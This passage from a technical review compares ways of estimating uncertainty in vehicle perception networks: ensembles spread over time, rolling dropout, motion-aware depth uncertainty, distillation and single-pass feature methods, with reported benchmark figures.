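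The "deep ensemble" here is also weaker than the usual kind because all five members shared one frozen, pretrained encoder, and only the decoders and output layers were trained separately. This kept the ensemble to 89 million parameters, compared with about 216 million for five complete detectors. If the encoder filters out a change caused by fog, that change cannot produce disagreement among the predictions of any method in the table. A fully separate ensemble might have done better in fog, but the experiment did not include one.

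The times cover only the decoder, running on a workstation graphics card, and a vehicle's chip may well be slower. The deep ensemble's members ran one after another to save memory. At 30 frames a second, a decoder time of 18.4 ms would leave less than 15 ms for the encoder and everything else.

### Spreading the members over time

A car usually sees the same object in many successive frames, so different ensemble members can process different frames. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (Meding, Bodin and colleagues, 2023) calls this Deep Ensembles Spread Over Time (DESOT). With five members, the first network processes frame 1, the second processes frame 2, and so on, with the first network running again on frame 6. The system averages the predictions over all the frames. This requires only one pass per frame, but all five networks still need training and storage.

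The DESOT test used about 30,000 sequences of European traffic signs, each with 11 frames taken at 15 frames a second. A tracker had already cut out the sign in every frame. The last column shows how often an entropy threshold correctly separated known signs from kinds missing from the training data.

| Method | Passes per frame | Accuracy | Accuracy on rare signs | ECE | Known or unfamiliar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
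| Single network | 1 | 97.3% | 87.7% | 2.9% | 89.5% |
| Dropout | 1 | 97.1% | 85.5% | 4.0% | 91.0% |
| DESOT, 5 members | 1 | 97.6% | 89.5% | 2.3% | 91.9% |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 5 | 97.6% | 89.4% | 2.3% | 91.9% |

DESOT matched the full ensemble with a fifth of the computation. Most of the benefit came from using several frames rather than several networks. A single network given only one frame was right 94.9% of the time. Averaging over frames added 2.5 points, and alternating the networks added another 0.3. Temperature scaling raised the single network's score in the last column to 91.6%, almost the same as the ensembles'. Meding and colleagues chose each threshold using half of the sequences, including some with unfamiliar signs, but a carmaker would not have such sequences for a truly new domain.

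Memory may still be a problem. In principle the computer needs only one network at a time, but Meding and colleagues expect that in practice it would have to keep at least two loaded.

Rolling Monte Carlo dropout applies the same idea to a single network. In their work on segmentation in bad weather, Vogt and colleagues also ran the network once per frame with dropout on and compared the classes it gave each pixel over the last few frames. A window of three frames takes three passes in total, while ordinary dropout with three passes on each frame takes nine.

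The pixels here, unlike the traffic signs, are not tracked from frame to frame. Suppose a pixel shows road in two frames and the edge of a passing car in the third. Even if the network labels all three correctly, the votes are split two to one and the scoring formula gives an uncertainty of 0.42, so motion is counted as disagreement. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the camera itself moves 3.7 m between the first and last of nine frames, so many pixels near the edges of objects will change class.

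On 20 driving videos, average uncertainty rose from 0.033 with a window of three frames to 0.065 with nine. Nine ordinary dropout passes on a single frame gave only 0.035, so almost half of the nine-frame uncertainty seems to come from changes between images. At lower frame rates, the nine-frame uncertainty rose as high as 0.118. Vogt and colleagues report both 0.022 and 0.032 for three ordinary passes, so it is unclear how much a three-frame window adds.

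An alarm based on this score would need a threshold that depends on the car's speed, because a threshold chosen in city traffic could set off false alarms on a motorway. Closed-loop shift is also a risk, because a car that brakes in response to the alarm would reduce the motion between frames and so lower the score, even if the network's perception of the scene had not improved.

For depth estimation, a system can allow for the camera's motion by comparing predictions in three-dimensional space. The method UfM\* (Uncertainty from Motion\*), by Sudhakar and colleagues, does this in five steps:

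1. Run one network on the new image. With an ensemble, use a different member each time.
2. Convert the depth map into a small set of three-dimensional Gaussians, which are blobs that each cover part of a surface.
3. Use the camera's known movement to find which earlier blobs should cover the same surfaces.
4. Measure how far the matching blobs are apart in position and shape, and keep a running average.
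5. Give each pixel an uncertainty based on the blobs near its estimated position.

If the network estimates that a wall is 4 m away in one image and the camera then moves 1 m towards it, the next estimate should be 3 m. A second estimate of 4 m would count as disagreement, even though it matches the first.

Sudhakar and colleagues trained depth networks on one set of indoor scenes and tested them on 100 sequences from another. An ordinary ensemble of ten had a calibration error of 0.17 and used 1,857 millijoules per image to estimate uncertainty. Alternating the members with UfM\* lowered the error to 0.12 and the energy to 66 millijoules. A version with one network, which also predicted its own noise, had an error of 0.13 and used 61 millijoules and less than 1 MB of extra memory. UfM\* also ran at 30 frames a second on a miniature car with a Raspberry Pi computer.

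The method assumes a static scene, but vehicles in real traffic move. If the car ahead moves 1 m between two views, correct estimates will disagree by 1 m. UfM\* finds no disagreement on surfaces the camera has seen only once, or when the network makes the same mistake from every angle.

A test on KITTI-360, a set of real driving recordings, showed how serious such mistakes can be. The depth networks were trained only on indoor scenes, and their accuracy outdoors was close to zero. Both the ordinary ensemble and UfM\* remained overconfident, because the predictions differed much less from each other than from the true distances. This shift was much larger than most cars will encounter, but a shift of this kind should also be the easiest to detect.

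### Training one network to estimate the uncertainty

Distillation trains a single network, the student, to reproduce the output of an ensemble, the teacher. In the usual version, which *Uncertainty-Aware Retinal Vessel Segmentation via Ensemble Distillation* (2025) applies to medical images, the student learns the teacher's averaged class probabilities. The vehicle then runs only the student, which has one set of weights and takes one pass per frame.

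A student trained only on the ensemble's average prediction can't learn the difference between an ambiguous smudge and unfamiliar snow, because averaging removes the disagreement between members. Distribution distillation trains the student to output the spread of the members' predictions too. For example, the student can output the settings of a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to different sets of class probabilities. With two classes, the settings (50, 50) and (0.5, 0.5) both give each class an average probability of 50%. The standard deviation is 0.05 for (50, 50), which suits the smudge because the members agree that it is ambiguous, and 0.35 for (0.5, 0.5), which suits the snow because they disagree about it.

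A student that copies the ensemble's spread perfectly in its training domain may still fail to do so in other domains. If the training images all show summer, the ensemble members mostly agree on them, so the training data contains few examples of strong disagreement and none of snow. The student's uncertainty estimate for snow then comes from a single network processing unfamiliar input, which is the problem the ensemble was meant to solve.

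The evidence comes mostly from outside driving, and it is mixed:

- In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026), a study of internet traffic, a student trained by distribution distillation was the worst of the compared models at detecting unknown classes with one common score. The teacher's members hardly disagreed, however, so the student had little to learn from them.
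- *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested a Dirichlet student on unfamiliar kinds of text. It detected them well in some cases and sometimes better than its teacher. Since a student can't learn this advantage from the teacher, the paper attributes it to side effects of the training or of the Dirichlet output.
- Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, argue that existing methods lose uncertainty partly because smaller networks vary less. Their own method treats the members as samples from a random process and trains the student to reproduce that process. They report that it works well under distribution shift.

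A carmaker could reduce the problem by distilling on a wider range of images. The teacher supplies the targets, so recordings of snow or artificial fog would not need human labels. The student would still learn any wrong answer that the teacher's members agree on.

Other single-pass methods work without a teacher by checking whether the network's internal features for a new image resemble those of the training images. This check fails if the network gives a snowy road the same features as a dry one, a problem known as feature collapse. To prevent it, some methods constrain the network so that different inputs keep different features. Others train it to reconstruct the image from its features, so that it can't discard too much information.

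*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) tested three such methods on street scenes. SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so its predictions become less certain far from the training data. DDU and MIR estimate how common an input's features are in the training set. One test used Cityscapes images with artificial damage such as noise and blur. The other used the CARLA simulator, with training at midday and testing as the sun went down and rain increased. The table shows the AUROC for separating misclassified pixels from correct ones.

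| Method | Damaged Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, single network | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| MIR | 72.9% | 74.4% |
| DDU | 73.1% | 46.7% |

DDU did slightly worse than guessing in CARLA. SNGP nearly matched the ensemble on Cityscapes, but in CARLA it was no better than the softmax entropy of an ordinary network, although Postels and colleagues claimed that SNGP consistently outperformed softmax entropy. The ensemble beat softmax entropy by only one or two points, a small gain for several times the computation.

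DDU and MIR could still serve as a shift alarm despite their poor results. Unusual features show that an image is unfamiliar, but they are a poor guide to which pixels are wrong, because the network may still label most of the image correctly. Postels and colleagues note that methods of this type have done well at detecting unfamiliar images. A vehicle could therefore use the features to detect an unusual frame and softmax entropy to find the doubtful pixels in it, computing both scores in the same pass.
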